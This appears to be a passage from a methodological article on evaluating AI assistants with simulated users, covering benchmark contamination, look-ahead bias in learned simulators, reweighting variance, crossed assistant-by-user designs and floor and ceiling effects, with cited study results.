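Benchmark tasks and their solutions often end up on the public web, where developers may collect them as training data. This *contamination* can affect either the assistant or the simulated user, with different consequences.

An assistant that has memorized some tasks depends less on the user. Suppose it recognizes 30% of the tasks and completes them with any user, while on the rest it succeeds 80% of the time with one user and 60% with another. Its scores are 86% and 72%, so the gap between the users shrinks from 20 points to 14. Keeping the assistant fixed doesn't cancel this effect, because the memorized tasks count toward both scores but show no difference between the users.

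A contaminated user can raise the assistant's score. In the τ-bench example with the basic economy ticket, the stored outcome contains only a cancellation. A user model that had seen this outcome in training might decline the assistant's offer of a new booking even if its private instructions didn't mention one. The assistant would then pass because the user had steered it to the right answer.

GPT-4o is older than τ-bench, but the other three user models in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment are newer. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the score was higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it was a more capable user or because it had seen the tasks. A model's age alone doesn't explain their results, since the lowest score came with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is also newer than the benchmark. The rise from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5 in *Rufus-Air* has the same two possible explanations.

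The most reliable check is to write new tasks of the same kind and compare the two users on them. If a 9-point gap on the public tasks falls to 2 points on equally difficult new ones, contamination is a plausible cause. Changing the names, products and correct outcomes of existing tasks takes less work. Tasks whose stored solutions the benchmark's designers have corrected are also useful, because a model that keeps producing the old, wrong outcome has probably memorized it. A program can also search the simulated user's messages for details, such as a valid item number, that appear in neither the user's instructions nor the assistant's messages.

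### Simulators learned from another assistant's conversations

A simulator trained on real conversations sounds more like a person, but the people in those conversations were reacting to a particular assistant. Tennenholtz and colleagues analyze a common way of building such a simulator. A language model reads each finished conversation and gives it a label, such as "easily frustrated" or "bought something". The simulator then learns to write the user's messages from this label and the conversation so far. In a test, the researcher chooses the label and lets the simulator talk to a new assistant.

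The label depends partly on what the old assistant did later in the conversation, so a simulator that receives it at the start is using information about the future. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this *look-ahead bias*.

Their example is a shopping assistant that can recommend one of two items. Customers buy item 1 in 80% of the cases where it is recommended, and item 0 in 20%. The old assistant recommended each item half the time, so half of the logged conversations ended in a purchase and were labeled "buyer". A new assistant always recommends item 1, and real customers would buy in 80% of its conversations. But the simulation still labels half of its customers "buyer" before the assistant speaks, so the simulated purchase rate stays at 50%.

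An assistant that always recommended item 0 would also get 50% in the simulation, although its true rate is 20%, so the simulation makes an excellent assistant and a poor one look equal. Testing the simulator with the old assistant would not expose this error, because the overall rate of 50% would be correct. The error would show only in the separate results for the two items, which would sell equally well in the simulation.

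In a fixed-assistant comparison, this error would look like an effect of the user. If the researcher held the new assistant fixed and replaced a simulator that reacts correctly with this one, the success rate would fall from 80% to 50%. The 30-point drop would come from the old assistant's recommendations, not from any difference between the customers.

Their first theorem gives the size of the error for any conversation. Let z be the label, let "old" mark probabilities calculated from the old assistant's logs, and let hₜ again be everything before turn t. Then

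$$\frac{P_{\text{sim}}^{\pi}(\tau)}{P^{\pi}(\tau)}=E_z\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P^{\text{old}}(z\mid h_t,u_t)}{P^{\text{old}}(z\mid h_t,u_t,a_t)}\right]$$

The left side compares how often conversation τ occurs in the simulation with how often it would occur with real users, when the assistant has policy π. On the right side, each turn contributes a fraction, the label's probability just before the assistant's reply divided by its probability just after. E is the average over the labels the annotator might give that conversation. If the assistant's replies give no information about the label, every fraction is 1 and the simulation is correct.

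In the shopping example, the probability of "buyer" is 0.5 before the recommendation and 0.8 after item 1. The ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which lowers the purchase rate for item 1 from its true value of 80% to 50%. For customers who leave, the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which raises their share from 20% to 50%. The new assistant's policy doesn't appear on the right side, so the size of the error for a given conversation depends only on the old assistant.

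### Why correcting the results afterwards is difficult

A researcher could try to repair the simulation by giving more weight to conversations that it produces too rarely. For each user message, the required weight is

$$\rho_t=\frac{P^{\text{new}}(u_t\mid h_t,z)}{P_{\text{sim}}(u_t\mid h_t,z)}$$

This is how likely the message is from a real user with label z who is talking to the new assistant, relative to its likelihood in the simulation. The weight of the user's side of a conversation is the product Wₜ = ρ₁ × … × ρₜ. With Vₜ as the variance of ρₜ at turn t, the second theorem is

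$$\mathrm{Var}(W_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}E\left[W_{t-1}^2V_t\right]$$

If Vₜ is at least some positive number η at every turn, it follows that

$$\mathrm{Var}(W_T)\ge(1+\eta)^T-1$$

Each turn's mismatch multiplies the mismatches before it, so the weights become exponentially more uneven. A few conversations then dominate the corrected result.

Tennenholtz and colleagues give a one-turn example in which customers make request A or request B equally often. The old assistant succeeds with 100% of A requests and 50% of B requests, so two-thirds of its successful conversations begin with A. A stricter new assistant succeeds with 50% of A and 10% of B, so A makes up five-sixths of its successes. For simulated customers labelled "successful", the weights are 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, with a variance of 0.125. If a mismatch of that size recurred at every turn, the variance after ten turns would be at least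 1.125¹⁰ − 1, or about 2.2. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted conversations would then be worth no more than about 310 unweighted ones.

Even a simulator that has learned the logs perfectly has this problem. The theorem concerns the weights, though, so a researcher who doesn't use them avoids the extra variance but keeps the bias. With a new assistant, a mismatch at every turn is likely but not guaranteed, so the exponential bound won't apply to every test.

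### Three remedies and their results

The most direct remedy is to use only traits that were fixed before the conversation, such as the customer's age or the goal stated at the outset. The assistant's replies can't affect these, so the ratio in the first theorem is 1. This requires information collected beforehand, for example through a questionnaire, because a personality that an annotator infers from the finished conversation can still reflect how the old assistant treated the person.

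Another option is to replace the label for the whole conversation with a state that changes at every turn, such as the user's current mood or confusion. An annotator estimates each state from the conversation up to that point, and the simulator learns to predict the state before writing the message. This avoids using information from later turns, but the researcher can no longer decide in advance that the user will end up angry.

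The third remedy is to give the simulator information about the new assistant. During training, the simulator receives each assistant's system prompt along with the label, so it can learn how the same kind of user behaves with different assistants. If the new assistant's prompt is secret, a short description of the assistant's observed behavior can be used instead. This remedy works only as well as the simulator generalizes to assistants it was not trained with.

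Tennenholtz and colleagues first tested the bias on real ChatGPT conversations, without changing the assistant's style. The real conversations averaged 4.3 user turns, compared with 7.4 for a simulator given a summary of the whole conversation and 4.8 for one given turn-by-turn states. Turn-by-turn states helped much less on other measures. Real users wrote highly detailed requests in 11.5% of conversations, compared with 24.5% for the simulator with the summary and 21.1% for the one with turn-by-turn states. Real users refined their requests step by step in 48.4% of conversations, while the two simulators did so in 28.7% and 30.2%. A simulator with no label reached only 32.3%, so look-ahead bias can't be the main reason for that shortfall.

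The remedies did better than the standard simulator when the assistant changed. The simulators were trained on people's conversations with nine shopping assistants and tested with four others. With an extremely terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per message. The standard simulator wrote 25.4, and a simulator with both remedies, turn-by-turn states and knowledge of the assistant, wrote 11.8. In the standard simulator's longest conversations, the variance in total words per conversation was 7.2 times the human value. With both remedies, it was 1.07 times.

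To regain some control over the user, Tennenholtz and colleagues set its starting mood and a rule for how quickly its patience runs out, then let the mood develop from there. They ran 500 conversations with each assistant. The table shows the percentage in which the user became frustrated.

| Assistant | Real users | Label "ends frustrated" | Average patience | Low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
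| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4 | 77.4 | 14.8 | 38.6 |
| Sympathetic listener | 8.1 | 78.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Terse matchmaker | 11.9 | 75.6 | 16.6 | 32.4 |
| Distracted enthusiast | 8.9 | 75.2 | 11.0 | 14.6 |

With the label, about three-quarters of users became frustrated whichever assistant they talked to, so the test couldn't distinguish a soothing assistant from an irritating one. With the patience rule, replacing the average user with an impatient one raised frustration by 24 points with the expert and not at all with the listener. This interaction comes from the two sides responding to each other, not from the training logs. However, the study included no people known to be impatient, so only the results for average patience can be compared with data from real people. The simulations also used imitations of the assistants, trained on the original assistants' replies.

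Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced ten faults, one of which is of the same kind. In that case, the simulated user stayed dissatisfied because the original person had been. This fault lowered agreement with a reference ranking of assistants by 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, a small but statistically reliable drop.

The learned user in Suh and colleagues' experiment may have a mild form of this problem. A language model wrote the goal for each simulated conversation after reading the original one, so the goal could include ideas that ChatGPT had suggested. Their additional learned user came from conversations with other assistants, so it helps check for habits specific to the original conversations. It can't rule out a bias that both simulators share from being built in the same way.

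### Testing a simulator with a deliberately bad assistant

It is easiest to tell whether a simulator has learned how people react, or only how they behaved with one assistant, when the data include conversations with two very different assistants. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected such data from 897 paid participants in 4,146 conversations about clothes. They randomly assigned about 80% of the shopping tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to one instructed to be confusing, misread keywords and dwell on irrelevant trivia. The bad assistant also had a weaker product search. Participants' average frustration rose from 0.06 with the helpful assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, and their satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

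Meshi and colleagues then built simulators using only conversations with the good assistant, and had them talk to the bad one. One was a Gemini model fine-tuned on the human conversations, and another looked up three similar conversations as examples before each message. Both showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had done. They behaved more like people than a simulator with only a prompt did. The simulator that looked up examples also adapted when its examples came from conversations with the bad assistant and it talked to the good one. There were too few conversations with the bad assistant to fine-tune a simulator for this reverse test.

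These results don't contradict the theorems. The simulators in *ConvApparel* learned from the conversation so far and had no label describing how it would end. Tennenholtz and colleagues note that leaving out the label avoids look-ahead bias, but the researcher then can't request a particular kind of user.

The simulators adapted in the right direction, but their conversations were still easy to tell from human ones. A classifier trained on examples did so with 99% accuracy, and one that used only single words and word pairs reached 92%. A language model rated users' frustration by reading the conversations, and its ratings correlated at only about 0.17 with what participants said they had felt. Human readers' ratings correlated at 0.12, so much of the shift that the simulators reproduced is in how users appear to others. The test also covers only one kind of bad assistant. A simulator that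 reacts plausibly to confusing answers may still react wrongly to an assistant that is polite and competent but far too wordy.

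## Adding a second assistant

Running a second assistant with the same two simulated users on the same tasks can show whether the new user is harder for every assistant or only for the one first tested. If both assistants' scores drop by about the same amount, the new user is probably harder in general. If only one assistant's score drops, the drop comes from that assistant's pairing with the new user.

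### The smallest useful design

With two assistants and two users, the averages give the user-side and assistant-side effects, and the interaction is the gap between the two assistants' user-side effects:

$$C=(S_{11}-S_{12})-(S_{21}-S_{22})$$

In the earlier invented example, the change of user cost assistant A 20 points and assistant B 4, so C is 16 points.

*SWE-INTERACT* contains a real experiment of this size. When GPT-5.5 replaced Claude Opus 4.7 as the user, the success rate of the GPT-5.5 assistant fell from 25.3% to 24.0%, while that of the Claude Opus 4.8 assistant rose from 22.7% to 30.7%. The change reversed the ranking of the two assistants. Testing only GPT-5.5 as the assistant would have suggested that the choice of user hardly matters. *SWE-INTERACT* attributes the better performance with the GPT-5.5 user to the assistant having the complete requirements by the end, but only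 Opus 4.8 improved.

The interaction is 9.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The four percentages correspond to 19, 18, 17 and 23 successes out of 75. If there was one conversation per task, the interaction's standard error would be about 10 points if the scores were independent. It would be somewhat smaller here because the pairings share the same tasks.

C contains the noise of four scores, whereas a comparison of two users with one assistant contains the noise of two, so C's standard error is about 1.4 times as large. With the run-to-run variation in Sierra's retail results, 115 tasks and one run per pairing give a standard error of 6.3 points. Three runs per pairing reduce it to 3.6 points, which is enough to detect an interaction of about 10 points with 80% power. This takes 1,380 conversations, or about $210 at the GPT-4.1 prices for τ²-bench. Both standard errors assume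 that the interaction is the same on every task. A researcher with the individual results can drop that assumption by calculating C for each task and using the spread of those values.

The two assistants should come from different developers, because variants of one model may react to users in the same way. A third assistant is worth adding when the first two give different results, since it can show which of them is unusual.

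### Dividing up the variance

With more pairings, a researcher can estimate what share of the variation in scores comes from each source. Suppose each of I assistants is paired with each of J users, and every pairing runs through all the tasks R times. The calculation uses *mean squares*, which are sums of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary. To get the mean square for the interaction, the researcher takes each pairing's average, subtracts the value predicted from the assistant and user averages, and squares the difference. The researcher then adds up the squares, multiplies by R and divides by (I − 1)(J − 1).

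If σ² with a subscript stands for the variance of each term, the mean squares have these expected values:

| Source | Expected mean square |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs | σ²_ε |
| Interaction | σ²_ε + Rσ²_γ |
| Users | σ²_ε + Rσ²_γ + IRσ²_β |
| Assistants | σ²_ε + Rσ²_γ + JRσ²_α |

Subtracting the first row from the second and dividing by R gives the interaction variance. Subtracting the second row from the third or fourth gives the other two variances in the same way. Without repeated runs there is no first row, and the second estimates σ²_ε + σ²_γ, so the interaction can't be separated from the noise. The estimates also need more than four pairings to be useful, because in a two-by-two experiment the interaction row is calculated from the single number C.

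*MIMESIS* provides suitable data. Phan, Huynh and colleagues trained several versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B, and tested each with nine simulated users that were not part of the training. Five of the users were general-purpose models, and four were simulators released by other researchers. The score combines eight kinds of task, including travel planning, persuasion and τ-bench, and three of the eight were not in the training.

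One version of the assistant learned with GPT-5.5 as the user, and a second learned by the same method with the MIMESIS simulator. A third also used MIMESIS, but after each reply another model read the simulator's private thoughts and next message and wrote a short note on how the reply could have been better. Training then gave more weight to the parts of the reply that became more probable when the assistant was given the note. A fourth version, InfoPO, gave extra credit to turns in which the user's feedback changed what the assistant did next.

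| Version of the assistant | Lowest score | Highest score | Average over nine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.1 | 19.8 | 18.5 |
| Trained with GPT-5.5 | 24.5 | 27.6 | 26.1 |
| InfoPO, trained with MIMESIS | 24.8 | 28.1 | 26.6 |
| Trained with MIMESIS | 27.2 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
| Trained with MIMESIS and coaching | 29.7 | 32.5 | 31.1 |

For the three versions in the main comparison (the second, fourth and fifth rows), the mean squares are 58.7 for assistants, 3.10 for users and 0.41 for the interaction row. There is one score per pairing, so R is 1. The user variance is (3.10 − 0.41)/3, or 0.90, and the assistant variance is (58.7 − 0.41)/9, or 6.47. Assistants account for 83% of the total variance, users for 12%, and interaction and noise together for 5%.

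The interaction's share of that 5% depends on the noise. If repeated runs of one pairing had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their variance would be 0.25, leaving 0.16 for the interaction, or 2% of the total. With a standard deviation of 0.64, noise would account for the full 5%. The split matters little here, because even the full 5% is small.

These shares apply to three versions of the same model, each trained differently. Assistants from different developers may vary more in how they react to users, so a small interaction here is weak evidence that the interaction would be small among them.

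### The repeat with Gemini

Zhou and colleagues also tested a second assistant in their study of how closely simulated users resemble people. Five of their 31 simulated users repeated each of the 165 tasks once, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant in place of GPT-5.2. The table shows the User-Sim Index, which is higher for more humanlike simulated users, and the calibration error, which measures how far the assistant's success rates with simulated users are from its success rates with people.

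| Simulated user | Index, GPT-5.2 | Index, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Calibration error, GPT-5.2 | Calibration error, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 79.1 | 0.111 | 0.113 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.5 | 70.8 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 74.6 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 66.6 | 0.129 | 0.156 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.1 | 65.5 | 0.339 | 0.105 |

Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o changed places in the index ranking, and they had been 0.3 points apart. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the index captures intrinsic properties of the simulators rather than artifacts of one assistant. Chance would usually produce less agreement, since only 5 of the 120 possible orders match the original or differ from it by one swap of adjacent simulators.

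The components of the index changed far more than the ranking did. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from by far the largest calibration error to the smallest, which added 3.9 points to its index, but its score for reactions to errors fell from 59.9 to 43.9. It finished last with both assistants. With GPT-5.2 as the assistant, it was last because of its calibration error, although its behavior was closer to people's than Gemini 3 Flash's was, averaging 58.1 against 53.9 over the four behavioral scores. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was last because its behavioral average was the lowest of the five.

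The survey ratings, which make up a sixth of the index, have identical scores in both sets of results, down to the margins of error, even though the simulators had held new conversations. Zhou and colleagues probably carried these scores over from the first experiment. Keeping this part of the index constant makes the simulators' ranking more likely to stay the same.

The human reference also stayed the same, because the participants had talked only to GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore advise against comparing the index values directly. The same problem affects the calibration error. GPT-3.5 Turbo's low error means that Gemini's success rates with it were close to those of GPT-5.2 with people. If Gemini were to succeed in 78% of tasks with people but only 64% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the simulator would be 14 points too hard, yet it would look almost perfect when compared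 with GPT-5.2's 63.6% with people.

The simulated users' behavior also depended on the assistant. The score for communication style rose by 10 to 20 points for all five when Gemini replaced the first assistant. People might also have written differently to Gemini, so it is unclear whether the simulators became more humanlike. The repeat supports a rough ordering, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash resembles people more than Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo do, but it can't show that each simulator has a fixed degree of realism. The published margins of error don't show how much the results of a single run might vary, because they describe differences between the three groups of participants.

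A similar mismatch seems to affect *MIMESIS*. It gives GPT-5.5's success rate on τ-bench as 63.6% with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% with three general-purpose models as the user. But 63.6% is also GPT-5.2's rate in the study with 451 people, and *MIMESIS* describes no new participants. If it is the same figure, the gap of about 20 points reflects both the switch from real to simulated users and the switch from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. A simulator that lowers GPT-5.5's success rate to 63.6% might then be harder for the assistant than real people are.

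### Do assistants keep their order?

Someone choosing between assistants may care less about the exact scores than about which assistant is better. The three main versions in *MIMESIS* ranked in the same order with all nine users. By contrast, InfoPO scored higher on average than the version trained with GPT-5.5, but lower with three of the nine users.

The size of the gaps explains this difference. If Δ is the average gap between two assistants and s is the standard deviation of the interaction and noise in one score, the chance that a new user reverses their order is roughly

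$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean square of 0.41 gives an s of 0.64. For the 0.55-point gap between InfoPO and the version trained with GPT-5.5, the chance is 27%, or two or three reversals in nine users. For the 1.6-point gain from coaching it is 4%, and for the 3.4-point gain from replacing GPT-5.5 with MIMESIS it is practically zero. A claim that rankings are robust should therefore say how far apart the assistants were.

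An overall score can also hide large reversals. In the persuasion task, with GPT-5.6 as the user, the coached assistant scored 68.7 and the untrained one scored 57.5. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the user, the coached assistant scored 28.2 and the untrained one scored 54.8. Coaching and the training that came with it appear to raise the score by 11 points or lower it by 27, depending on the user. Someone building an assistant for that kind of task would learn little from the stable overall order.

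Even when the order is stable, scores from different users are not comparable. The version trained with GPT-5.5 scored 27.6 with its easiest user, and the version trained with MIMESIS scored 27.2 with its hardest. A leaderboard that combined those two results would put the weaker assistant first, although it scored lower than the other with all nine users.

Agreement among simulators doesn't show that people would rank the assistants the same way. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this with nine assistants that build things like web apps and games. Their reference ranking came from about 1,000 real sessions per assistant. A language model labelled each user reaction. An assistant's score rose when users accepted its work or ended the session, and fell when they corrected or rejected the work. The researchers then had six simulators replay 351 other sessions and ranked the assistants by the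 simulated reactions.

In the test with nine assistants, the method of SimulatorArena, a 2025 study by Dou, Galley and colleagues, had the best agreement, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of assistants in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine assistants form 36 pairs, so 0.67 means that 30 were in the right order and 6 in the wrong order. According to the summary by Zhou and colleagues, SimulatorArena itself covered mathematics and writing, with 909 conversations and 18 assistants, and its simulators agreed better with human ratings when they were also given information about the user's profile.

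A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.44, or 26 pairs right and 10 wrong. A random order would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Yet this simulator had the highest score for matching the behavior of real users as a group, 87 out of 100, compared with 79 for SimulatorArena's method. The difference in ranking agreement is only four pairs, so it doesn't establish which simulator ranks assistants better. It does show that the simulator with the most humanlike behavior may not produce the best ranking. The same language model labelled both the real and the simulated reactions, so any bias it has toward certain assistants could inflate the agreement.

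*DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of chart and spreadsheet tasks, compared several models as the simulated user. In 50 of its tasks, the user asks for a chart in ambiguous terms and the assistant has to find out what the user wants. The simulated user refuses questions that try to obtain code or hidden details, and answers the rest from a list of true intentions. More capable user models generally led to higher scores for the assistants. Meng and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini, partly because they consider it the most consistent choice for measuring the most an assistant can do. That aim is reasonable, but scores obtained with a user that brings out an assistant's best performance may overstate how well the assistant would do with ordinary customers.

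They also checked 150 conversations by hand and report correlations with human ratings of 0.86 for GPT-5 mini, 0.83 for o4-mini and 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. They give the p-value for the first only as "below 0.04". Across 150 independent conversations, a correlation of 0.86 would have a p-value far below one in a million, so the calculation may have used only about six averages, which would be too few to distinguish the three correlations. *DV-World* reports that its ranking of assistants is largely stable, but it tested this by changing the judge, not the user.

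A crossed experiment should also check that each simulated user behaves consistently with every assistant. *SWE-Together* (2026) measured how well one simulator reproduced the original users' requests in coding sessions with seven assistants. The score was between 0.70 and 0.72 with six of them and 0.68 with GPT-5.5. *SWE-Together* suggests that the score was lower with GPT-5.5 because a capable assistant leaves the user fewer occasions to repeat a request. Since the scores are close, requests the simulator failed to reproduce are unlikely to explain large differences between the assistants. But the score does not measure the simulator's tone or leniency, which could still affect one assistant more than another.

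If the claim is about real users, the second assistant also needs to be tested in conversations with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for a broad comparison of the assistants, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. Researchers should then report whether the assistants rank the same with people as with simulators. This costs much less than repeating the full experiment with people, although a small set of tasks can confirm only fairly large gaps between assistants.

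### Floors and ceilings

An assistant that nearly always fails, or nearly always succeeds, leaves little room for the user to make a difference. If its success rate averages p over two users, the largest possible gap between them is

$$2\min(p,\,1-p)$$

An assistant that averages 95% can show a gap of at most 10 points, and one that averages 3% a gap of at most 6.

The τ-bench results in *MIMESIS* show a clear floor effect. The untrained assistant completed only one to five of the 165 tasks (0.6% to 3.0%) with each of the nine simulated users. After training with MIMESIS, the assistant's success rate ranged from 7.3% with the simulator Sotopia-7B to 25.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Testing only the untrained assistant would have made the users look almost interchangeable, even though the trained assistant's success rate varied by 18 points across them.

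Converting the results to odds does not solve this problem. The untrained assistant completed five tasks with Sotopia-7B and two with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a ratio based on so few successes is too uncertain for a useful comparison.

A simulated user can also reduce every assistant's score to the minimum. When Claude Opus 5 played the user, its refusals in the persuasion task gave all five versions of the assistant a score of zero. This hid the differences between them and is probably part of the reason that training with MIMESIS raised the score by only 1.5 points with that user, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 points with the other eight. Leaving out the persuasion task for all users makes the comparison fairer than counting the zeros.

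Ceiling effects cause the same problem and are becoming more common as assistants improve on old benchmarks. Suppose a strong assistant scores 97% and 95% with two users, while a weaker one scores 70% and 50%. The strong assistant's score drops by 18 points less with the second user, but this interaction doesn't show that it handles that user better, because the tasks may be too easy for it. Harder tasks would show whether its score still drops less.

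The best remedy is to choose tasks on which each assistant succeeds roughly 30% to 70% of the time. The researcher should select them using separate runs, so that regression to the mean doesn't distort the scores. If no set of tasks suits both assistants, replacing one assistant is better than interpreting an interaction that the limits of the scale may have produced.

### When one assistant is enough

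A company testing its own product doesn't need a second assistant, because the interaction between its assistant and the simulated users is part of what it wants to measure. The result applies only to the version tested, so if the company changes the model or the system prompt, it should repeat at least part of the experiment.

One assistant is also enough to show that a benchmark's scores can depend on the user, or to reveal gross faults in a simulator, such as stating a false order number before the assistant has replied.

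Researchers need a second assistant to support any claim about assistants in general, or any explanation that refers to the assistant, such as an advantage with users from its own model family. If money is limited in these cases, they should drop some of the users before dropping the second assistant. Testing ten users with one assistant gives detailed results for that assistant, but it takes a second assistant, even with only two users, to get a first indication of whether the findings apply to another.
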